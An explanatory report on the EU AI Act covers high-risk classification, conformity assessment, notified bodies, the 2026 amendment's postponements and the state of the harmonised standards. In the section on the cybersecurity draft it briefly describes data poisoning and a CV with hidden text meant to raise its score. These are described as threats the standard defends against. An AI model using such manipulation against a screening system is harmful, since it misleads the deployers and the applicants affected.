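# Assessing AI under the EU AI Act: audit methods, competent bodies, evaluation standards and their prospects as a global reference

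## How Europe checks products, and what the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had produced until then. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, where a faulty system could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Most AI systems fall into the two lower levels and face light duties or none.

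The EU checks high-risk AI with the method it already uses to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices, but it created a separate approach for the large models behind chatbots. Under the Act, an AI system is a product or service that people use for a purpose, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can be built into many such products. The provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.

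A high-risk system goes through the European product procedure before sale, but a general-purpose model does not. No outside body certifies the model. Instead, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the company that provides it.

### How a teddy bear gets its CE mark

European product law once tried to put every technical detail into the statute. The "New Approach" of 1985 kept only "essential requirements" in the law and moved the details into technical standards, as Commission official Orsolya Deli-Vidács recounts in *The Blue Guide* (2024), a set of slides on the Commission's guide to product rules. A 2008 framework added common rules on assessing products, and a 2019 regulation strengthened the checks on goods already on sale. The law firm Cooley, in *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025), counts 30 EU legal acts that follow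 this template.

EU toy law requires that nothing on a toy for children under three, such as a teddy bear's plastic eyes, be small enough to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement, meaning one that sets the result and leaves the design to the maker. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service warns exporters in *Six steps to CE marking for goods sold within the EU* that such requirements are "very general in nature".

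The detail comes from a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standard for the bear is EN 71-1. A tester pulls on an eye with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. If the eye comes off and fits inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, the bear fails. A maker who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the bear meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't follow it must show by other means that the bear is safe.

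The next step is the conformity assessment, which shows before sale that the product meets the law. Makers may carry it out themselves in most cases, according to Danish Standards' *CE marking*. The bear's maker may do so if harmonised standards cover all the relevant risks and it has applied them in full. Otherwise it must send a specimen to a notified body, an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products. A lift always needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Manufacturers* describes two main forms of assessment by a notified body. The body may check the maker's quality management along with the design, or it may examine a sample of the product and then check that the finished goods match it.

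The maker then completes a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE, at least five millimetres high, on the bear. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its identification number may have to appear next to the letters. The mark is the maker's own statement, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval. Centexbel, a Belgian textile research centre, reminds manufacturers that they need no licence to use the mark and that they alone are responsible for the declaration. According to a European Union leaflet, the rest of the supply chain has smaller tasks. Importers verify that a foreign maker has taken the necessary steps, and distributors check that the mark and the papers are there.

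Public officials mostly check products after they go on sale. Each country has market surveillance authorities, which take products off the shelf, test them and can order a recall. The law firm CMS notes in *2022 Blue Guide* that the 2019 regulation gave these authorities better tools against online sellers and closer links with customs. The whole system depends on these later checks, because a dishonest maker can put the CE mark on a product that doesn't meet the rules. The European Commission evidently thinks the checks are too weak. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law in September that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. The European Commission (2026) wants to combine its revisions of the product framework, market surveillance and standardisation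 in a single European Product Act. The AI Act is therefore based on a framework that is being revised.

### What high-risk AI systems must meet

A high-risk AI system goes through the same basic steps as other products that carry the CE mark. Its provider must meet essential requirements, may follow harmonised standards, carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the system afterwards. The provider may do the assessment alone for most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and exam scoring, but not for every type of high-risk system.

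The essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks and reduces them throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data: the provider uses training and test data that suit the purpose and represent the people concerned, and looks for bias in them.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider keeps a file on the system's design, data, tests and risks from which others can judge it.
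- Article 12, record-keeping: the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- Article 13, transparency: the provider gives the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) instructions that explain what it can and cannot do.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can understand, override and stop the system.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system performs at a suitable level and withstands errors and attacks.

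The AI Act's requirements take a familiar form, but they are harder to test than those for toys. Article 10 asks for data that are "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Neither can be checked with a simple instrument like the cylinder used to test whether a toy bear's eye is a choking hazard. A toy standard turns a general phrase into a measurement on which most engineers would agree, whereas an AI standard has to settle questions that are partly about fairness, such as how many applicants over fifty a CV tool's test data must contain and how much worse the tool may do on them than on applicants of thirty.

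The Act also protects against more kinds of harm than the older product laws do. Toy law deals with injury and poisoning, whereas an AI system can deny a job applicant a chance, perhaps unlawfully, without any physical harm. One reason for the Act, according to the Commission's overview, is that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, so people cannot easily tell whether it treated them unfairly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists in its preamble the risks lawmakers had in mind: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

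A provider can change an AI system every week, whereas a toy bear is finished when it leaves the factory. The Act therefore requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, with documented procedures for design, testing and changes. For a toy maker, by contrast, an outside check of quality management is only one possible way to show compliance. Providers of high-risk AI systems must also follow a plan for monitoring the system once customers use it, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

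### Why a model gets no certificate

General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act and their own documentation requirements. According to a summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, Annex XI sets out the technical documentation for a model, Annex XII the information its provider must give to companies building on it, and Annex XIII the criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk". The Act uses that term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

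None of this leads to a CE mark. A company can release a model in Europe without approval from an outside body, though it must meet its obligations from the day of release. The list of codes that member states use to designate notified bodies reflects this. The European Parliament and Council added the list to the Act in 2026, with a code for generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models", but none for a model alone. Model providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, but this does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

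The split makes some sense, because product law judges a product against its intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, review contracts and find software flaws has no single purpose. The drawback is that a hiring tool's weaknesses may come from the model inside it, which the firm selling the tool often did not build and cannot inspect. The Act therefore requires the tool's provider and the model's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the tool's provider needs in order to comply. The amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

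Supervision is divided less neatly than assessment. The Commission alone supervises models. Since the amendment, its AI Office is also the only supervisor of many AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a model company sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. If an unrelated software firm builds the same tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool. In both cases, the tool is high-risk and needs a conformity assessment.

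Audit, evaluation, certification and inspection are distinct parts of this division of labour, though people often use the words interchangeably. An audit examines an organisation's procedures and records against set requirements. For example, a notified body may check whether a provider tests each update as its manual prescribes. An evaluation measures the behaviour of the AI itself. Testers give it tasks, or try to make it misbehave, and score the results. Certification is a notified body's formal written confirmation that a system or a quality system meets the requirements. Officials carry out inspections using legal powers, and the company need not have requested one. For systems the AI Office supervises, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal rooms.

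Audits, evaluations and certificates are not interchangeable. A provider with orderly procedures can pass an audit and still sell an inaccurate system. A model can go through hundreds of evaluations, some of them by outside experts, without receiving a certificate, because the Act does not provide for certifying models.

### The calendar, and why it slipped

The two halves of the Act run on different clocks, and the 2026 amendment moved them further apart.

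| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those obligations |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the extra time for models released before August 2025 |
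| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems listed by use (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

In December 2026, the part of the Act that involves certificates has yet to start, while the rest is in operation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the postponement the amendment's most consequential change. The amendment delayed the Annex III rules by sixteen months from their original date of 2 August 2026, and the Annex I rules by a year. It also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

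According to the preamble, the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs to an unjustifiable degree. As with the toy, a provider without a standard has only the law's general wording and no agreed test. Without designated notified bodies, a provider whose system needs an outside assessment cannot get one, and so cannot lawfully sell the system.

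Some of this was predictable. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The original timetable left two years between the Act's entry into force and the first high-risk deadline. Drafting had begun earlier, so the comparison is rough, but the schedule would have been tight even at the faster pace. The new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The call on the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time" is in the preamble, which does not bind it.

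The delay has a lasting effect because of the rule on older products. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling that type afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without being assessed. The number of systems that remain exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change, because few AI products go long without being changed. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

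## Finding out which assessment applies and who carries it out

A provider has to classify its product before it can know which deadline applies and whether it needs an outside assessor. The Act leaves this classification to the provider, and authorities may check it later. The provider can work through four questions in order:

1. Is the product an AI system, a general-purpose AI model or both?
2. If it is a system, is it high-risk, either as part of a regulated product or because of its use?
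3. If its use is on the high-risk list, does an exemption apply?
4. If it is high-risk, which procedure does Article 43 prescribe, and who carries it out?

Articles 6 and 43 mostly determine which assessment applies and who carries it out. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the July amendment changed them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples. The draft appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to use them as a starting point,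 so a provider that departs from them should keep a record of its reasons.

### System, model or both

An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer is an AI system, but one that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is not, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote. A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system when a company adds a user interface. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model therefore has duties for both the model and the chatbot.

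A chatbot has no single use, so its risk class depends on how the provider presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Terms of service that ban its use in recruitment do not exempt it if the provider's website shows it ranking CVs. This is a strict reading, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies. If the final version keeps this reading, many general assistants will be high-risk unless their providers clearly rule out high-risk uses in all their materials.

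### High-risk as part of a product

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product.

An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, as with a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area, or if its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This is not a safety purpose, but the AI is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. AI that only learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, since a fault would only lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

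The European Parliament and Council considered the original definition too unclear and narrowed it in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception cancels much of the narrowing. The gas appliance's AI is still covered, and the Commission's draft had already left out the heating schedule. The change may matter more for efficiency software whose failure could only damage property. The general definition still mentions danger to property but the exception does not, so such software appears to fall outside the definition. Under the amendment, outside assessments that a product needs solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, also do not count.

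Some product laws let a maker avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, as with the teddy bear. Under the Commission's draft, this option affects how the maker demonstrates compliance but doesn't change the AI's class. The maker therefore cannot conclude that the AI inside isn't high-risk because the product no longer "requires" an outside assessment.

### High-risk by use, and the exemption

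Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only certain uses within these areas are listed as high-risk. The list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, for example, but not software that scores only companies.

A provider whose system is on the list can still exempt it under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The examples come from the European Commission's draft:

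- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, and does not replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by converting CVs into a common file format.

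The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications can be exempt, but one that selects the qualifications cannot, because that selection affects who gets hired. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for an official's decision also goes beyond a procedural task.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance or reliability. This excludes almost any tool that ranks people. A tool can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. For example, software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it is not exempt if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

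A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale. Under the draft, the file should state the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission's consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The amendment has since shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

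### Five systems and their assessors

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure. The results differ considerably:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Internal control | The provider |
| Face recognition that identifies people in a crowd | Internal control or outside assessment | The provider may do it if it has fully applied standards covering the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
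| Software that interprets medical scans | Medical device procedure | Usually a notified body for medical devices |
| AI that stops an industrial robot | Machinery procedure | Depends on machinery law |
| High-risk system built on the provider's own model | Same as for a comparable system | The provider or, where the Act requires an outside assessment, a notified body acting for the Commission |

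The provider of the hiring tool must use internal control, in which it checks its own work, because Article 43(2) prescribes this procedure for every Annex III area except biometrics. The provider may pay an outside auditor for an opinion, but it cannot get a notified body's certificate under the Act. The codes for designating notified bodies cover biometric systems and regulated products, but not recruitment.

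Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. This includes a station camera that searches passing faces for missing persons, but not a phone that checks its owner's face or a camera that follows a red scarf. The provider may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking). It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The Act bans most live face recognition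 by police in public places, even if the system has passed its assessment.

For medical devices, the class of device largely determines which assessment applies and who carries it out. According to MedDeviceGuide, a specialist website, classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, while makers generally certify class I devices themselves. AI in the higher classes is high-risk only if it is the device itself or a safety component, although MedDeviceGuide calls it "automatically high-risk". Software in a scanner that only predicts when to reorder supplies, for example, would not qualify. High-risk AI goes through the device's own assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management. This procedure takes priority if the device is also on the Annex III list, as one that recognises emotions could be.

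Other product laws may allow self-assessment, and adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself remove that option. But where the option depends on following harmonised standards, the maker must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A toy maker that has followed every toy standard could therefore still need a notified body if the toy contains high-risk AI.

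Industrial machinery left this system in July 2026, when the amendment moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI in machinery can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but almost nothing else in the Act applies to it directly. The robot's maker follows the Machinery Regulation, which already requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Once the Commission has added AI requirements to that law, makers can meet them by following standards written for the AI Act until there are equivalent standards for machinery.

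The last case concerns companies that build a high-risk system on their own model. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment such a system needs, but it must entrust the work to notified bodies. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. This will rarely happen, because the AI Office has no authority over own-model systems related to Annex I products, and among Annex III systems only biometric ones can need an outside assessment. If a model company sells a hiring tool, it assesses the tool itself, just as a small software firm would. The AI Office is also responsible for outside assessments of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, but only where Article 43 requires them.

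### Counting the computation behind a model

Article 43 does not apply to models. A model's provider instead has to determine whether the model falls into the systemic-risk category, which brings additional duties. The Act presumes that it does if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

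Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the error. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

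The formula can overestimate computation for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because only the active ones should count. It can also underestimate the total, because the Act includes computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category if its capabilities are comparable. This matters because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation.

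Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Anyone adapting the 400-billion-parameter model above would need to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations to cross it, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

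A company can take on the duties of an AI system's provider without doing any computation, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way without knowing it. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

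### Common mistakes and how they come to light

The European Commission considers that a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because the Act itself requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. Its draft describes a background-check tool that labels applicants "high risk", so that some are excluded before anyone reads their file. An authority could check the tool's logs to see how often recruiters open the files of applicants it labels this way.

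Splitting a system into parts does not change which assessment applies either. One module might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the vacancy and a third sort the results. Each might look like a clerical aid, but they count as one system if their joint output materially influences the hiring decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together. The technical documentation would show how the modules connect.

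People classifying a product are likely to go wrong by relying on a harmless description such as "energy optimisation". The instructions and sales brochure show what the AI is for, but an engineer's analysis of what happens when it fails may reveal that it is a safety component. An outsider can check a provider's claim that its model is below the threshold if the numbers of parameters and training tokens are public. Otherwise, the Commission has to ask the provider for them.

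Wrongly claimed exemptions should be the easiest to find, because the provider has to register them. An entry for a product sold as a "candidate scoring" tool would give an authority reason to question the exemption, and the authority can then request the provider's written reasoning. The Commission also encourages buyers to consult the database. Under Article 80, an authority can evaluate the system, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

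Providers have to register a system as exempt in the database only if they accept that it is on the Annex III list and then claim an exemption. If a provider wrongly believes its system is not on the list, the database has no entry for it, and an authority would have to discover the system through a complaint, an advertisement or its own market research.

### The dispute over self-assessment

For most Annex III systems, the provider decides whether the system is high-risk and then whether it meets the requirements. Critics object that this leaves both decisions to the company with the most to gain from a favourable answer, while the people affected, such as rejected applicants, may never learn that an AI system was involved. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked in a joint opinion for outside assessment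 to be the general rule for high-risk AI.

Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience in product safety, whereas these systems posed different kinds of risk. This argument has some merit, since a notified body that can test lifts does not necessarily know whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, and its certificate could give false assurance. Outside assessors also have their own conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them.

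The Act does not consistently treat a lack of standards as a reason for outside scrutiny, though. Where there are no standards, a provider of face recognition must go to a notified body, but a provider of hiring tools still assesses itself. A shortage of assessors explains this difference better than the risks do, because hiring, credit and education tools would bring notified bodies far more work than biometrics alone.

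Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There will be little evidence of how well internal control prevents harm until well after December 2027, when providers first have to assess these systems.

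## The standards an assessment is measured against

A provider checking its own hiring tool and a notified body checking a face recognition system both need criteria for deciding whether the system passes. The Act's requirements are too general to supply them, so both depend largely on harmonised standards. As of early December 2026, only one standard written for the Act has the Commission's endorsement in the Official Journal, and it covers how a provider organises its work. The standards on the AI itself are still drafts.

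### From request to Official Journal

The Commission orders its AI standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Danish Standards runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards body.

The Commission made its first standardisation request, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, replaced it with a request that matched the final law. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, although CEN and CENELEC had already reported "significant delays" in September 2024. They missed the deadline, and the first standard came more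 than ten months late.

The request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own. The Commission wanted the other standards to cover it, particularly the one on quality management.

Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. Providers should read this annex first, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there. The Commission also asked for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", though only "where applicable". JTC 21 may build on international standards if they fit the Act's purpose. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, did not fit well enough to serve as the quality management standard.

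When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national standards bodies. Normally, the experts then revise the text and the members take a formal vote. After publication, the Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Until the Commission cites it, following the standard has no special legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that citation shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities.

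The European Commission relies on its own staff for this assessment, although it can also call on outside consultants. It described the arrangements in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and the way the standards fitted together. They used a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

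### The shortcut of October 2025

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would see only for information and final comments. If a draft then passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

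This saves time at the point where outsiders have the most influence. Suppose an equality body points out during the enquiry that a draft lets providers test a hiring tool for bias by sex but not by age. The experts could correct the text before the vote under the usual procedure, but with the shortcut the standard could be published with the gap. If the Commission cited that standard without restriction, providers could rely on it until a new version came out. National standards bodies also lose their second vote, so one that finds a serious flaw has to oppose the draft during the enquiry or accept it as it is.

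CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and points out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission's assessment is a further safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. But it would be under pressure to accept one, since providers would otherwise be left without the standard they had been waiting for. Without the shortcut, the delay would probably have been longer, and the lack of standards had already helped to push back the Act's deadlines.

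The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have gone through the full procedure, since its catalogue entry (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The effects of the shortcut will therefore appear in the later standards, which deal with the more contested subjects.

### EN 18286, a standard for the provider's procedures

EN 18286:2026 sets out how a provider should run its quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

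The October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas quality in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that filters out older applicants would be of poor quality even if employers were very pleased with it.

The draft's requirements follow the life of a product. A firm that makes a hiring tool would work through them roughly as follows:

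- **Strategy (clause 4).** The firm lists the legal requirements that apply and chooses how to meet each one. It can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or a technical solution of its own.
- **Management (clauses 5 to 7).** Its managers adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities, set measurable objectives and provide competent staff and resources.
- **Development (clause 8).** It plans the stages of design, manages its data, checks the tool against the requirements and documents the results.
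- **Operation (clause 9).** It controls its suppliers and any changes to the tool, monitors the tool in use, reports serious incidents and corrects faults.
- **Review (clause 10).** It examines whether the quality management system works and improves it.

The first of these steps shows how much the standard leaves open. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and meets a requirement with a method it developed itself, based on a detailed risk assessment. EN 18286 requires the company to record that choice but doesn't establish whether the method is good enough.

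The legal benefit is correspondingly narrow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard above all to Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard's Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act, reportedly adds only one sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. Even the link to Article 17 raises a legal question, because in its 2025 request the Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. Following the standard is still good evidence of compliance with Article 17, but a court might have to decide whether it creates a legal presumption.

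Following EN 18286 therefore doesn't establish that a system is accurate, robust or fair. Suppose an authority suspects that the hiring tool rates women's CVs lower than men's. The firm can cite the standard to defend its procedures for testing and for handling complaints, but it has to prove by other means that the ratings comply with Articles 10 and 15, which contain the requirements on data and accuracy.

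EN 18286 is the only standard with legal effect and the one that has least to do with the product, so it is a little odd that it came first. According to the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources, which is almost unavoidable because Article 17 regulates the provider.

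### The drafts, and who sets the limits

These are the main drafts that would cover the product itself:

| Draft | Subject | Article served | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry, draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In preparation |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry, submitted 28 May 2026 |
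| FprEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical methods of logging | 12, through prEN 18229-1 | Final draft by May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15(1), (3) and (4) | In preparation |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Enquiry, submitted 7 May 2026 |

An earlier title of prEN 18229-1 included logging, transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). The version submitted for enquiry deals only with logging, which leaves the other two subjects to another text.

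The draft standards contain few numerical limits like the 90 newtons that a toy bear's eye must withstand. They mostly require AI providers to set their own limits and justify them. The clearest example is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of a hiring tool would decide how often the tool may wrongly reject a suitable applicant, justify that limit, and then measure the tool against it.

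CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) bases its logging requirements on the kind of harm a system could do. If the harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider must make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft sets no fixed number of days for this, but the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more specific about what a provider has to do. It covers five kinds of weakness, including data poisoning, where an attacker plants manipulated examples in the training data, and inputs designed to mislead the system, such as a CV with hidden text that raises its score. For each, the provider has to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. The draft is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence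 is adequate. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation.

Under the Commission's request, providers must "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics and levels, though the standard may set these for particular kinds of system "where justified". The Commission also warns against confusing accuracy with statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers, which can be misleading. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone has a statistical accuracy of 95% but is useless. On data, the Commission asks JTC 21 to cover every element of Article 10 but gives no figure for how representative the data must be or how much bias is too much.

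It is reasonable to leave these choices to providers, because no single error rate could suit both a tool for reading cancer scans and one for sorting job applications, and providers could meet a poorly chosen number without making their systems safer. But two providers of similar hiring tools can set very different limits and both follow the standard. Most of these providers also assess themselves, so the same company may choose the limit, run the test and declare that it has passed. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 could reduce the problem by writing standards for particular uses, which the request allows, but those would take more time.

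According to their catalogue entries, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, went to enquiry more than 15 months late, and prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity, more than eight months late. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027 and the logging standard on 30 May 2027, so both would miss the target of late 2026. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, it would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, leaving providers three months before the Annex III rules start to apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

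A provider that wants to start now can work from the draft standards and record them in its compliance strategy as "other technical specifications". The drafts may change, and following them gives no presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications as the fallback

If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt common specifications through an implementing act under Article 41. A system that follows them has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its solution is at least equivalent.

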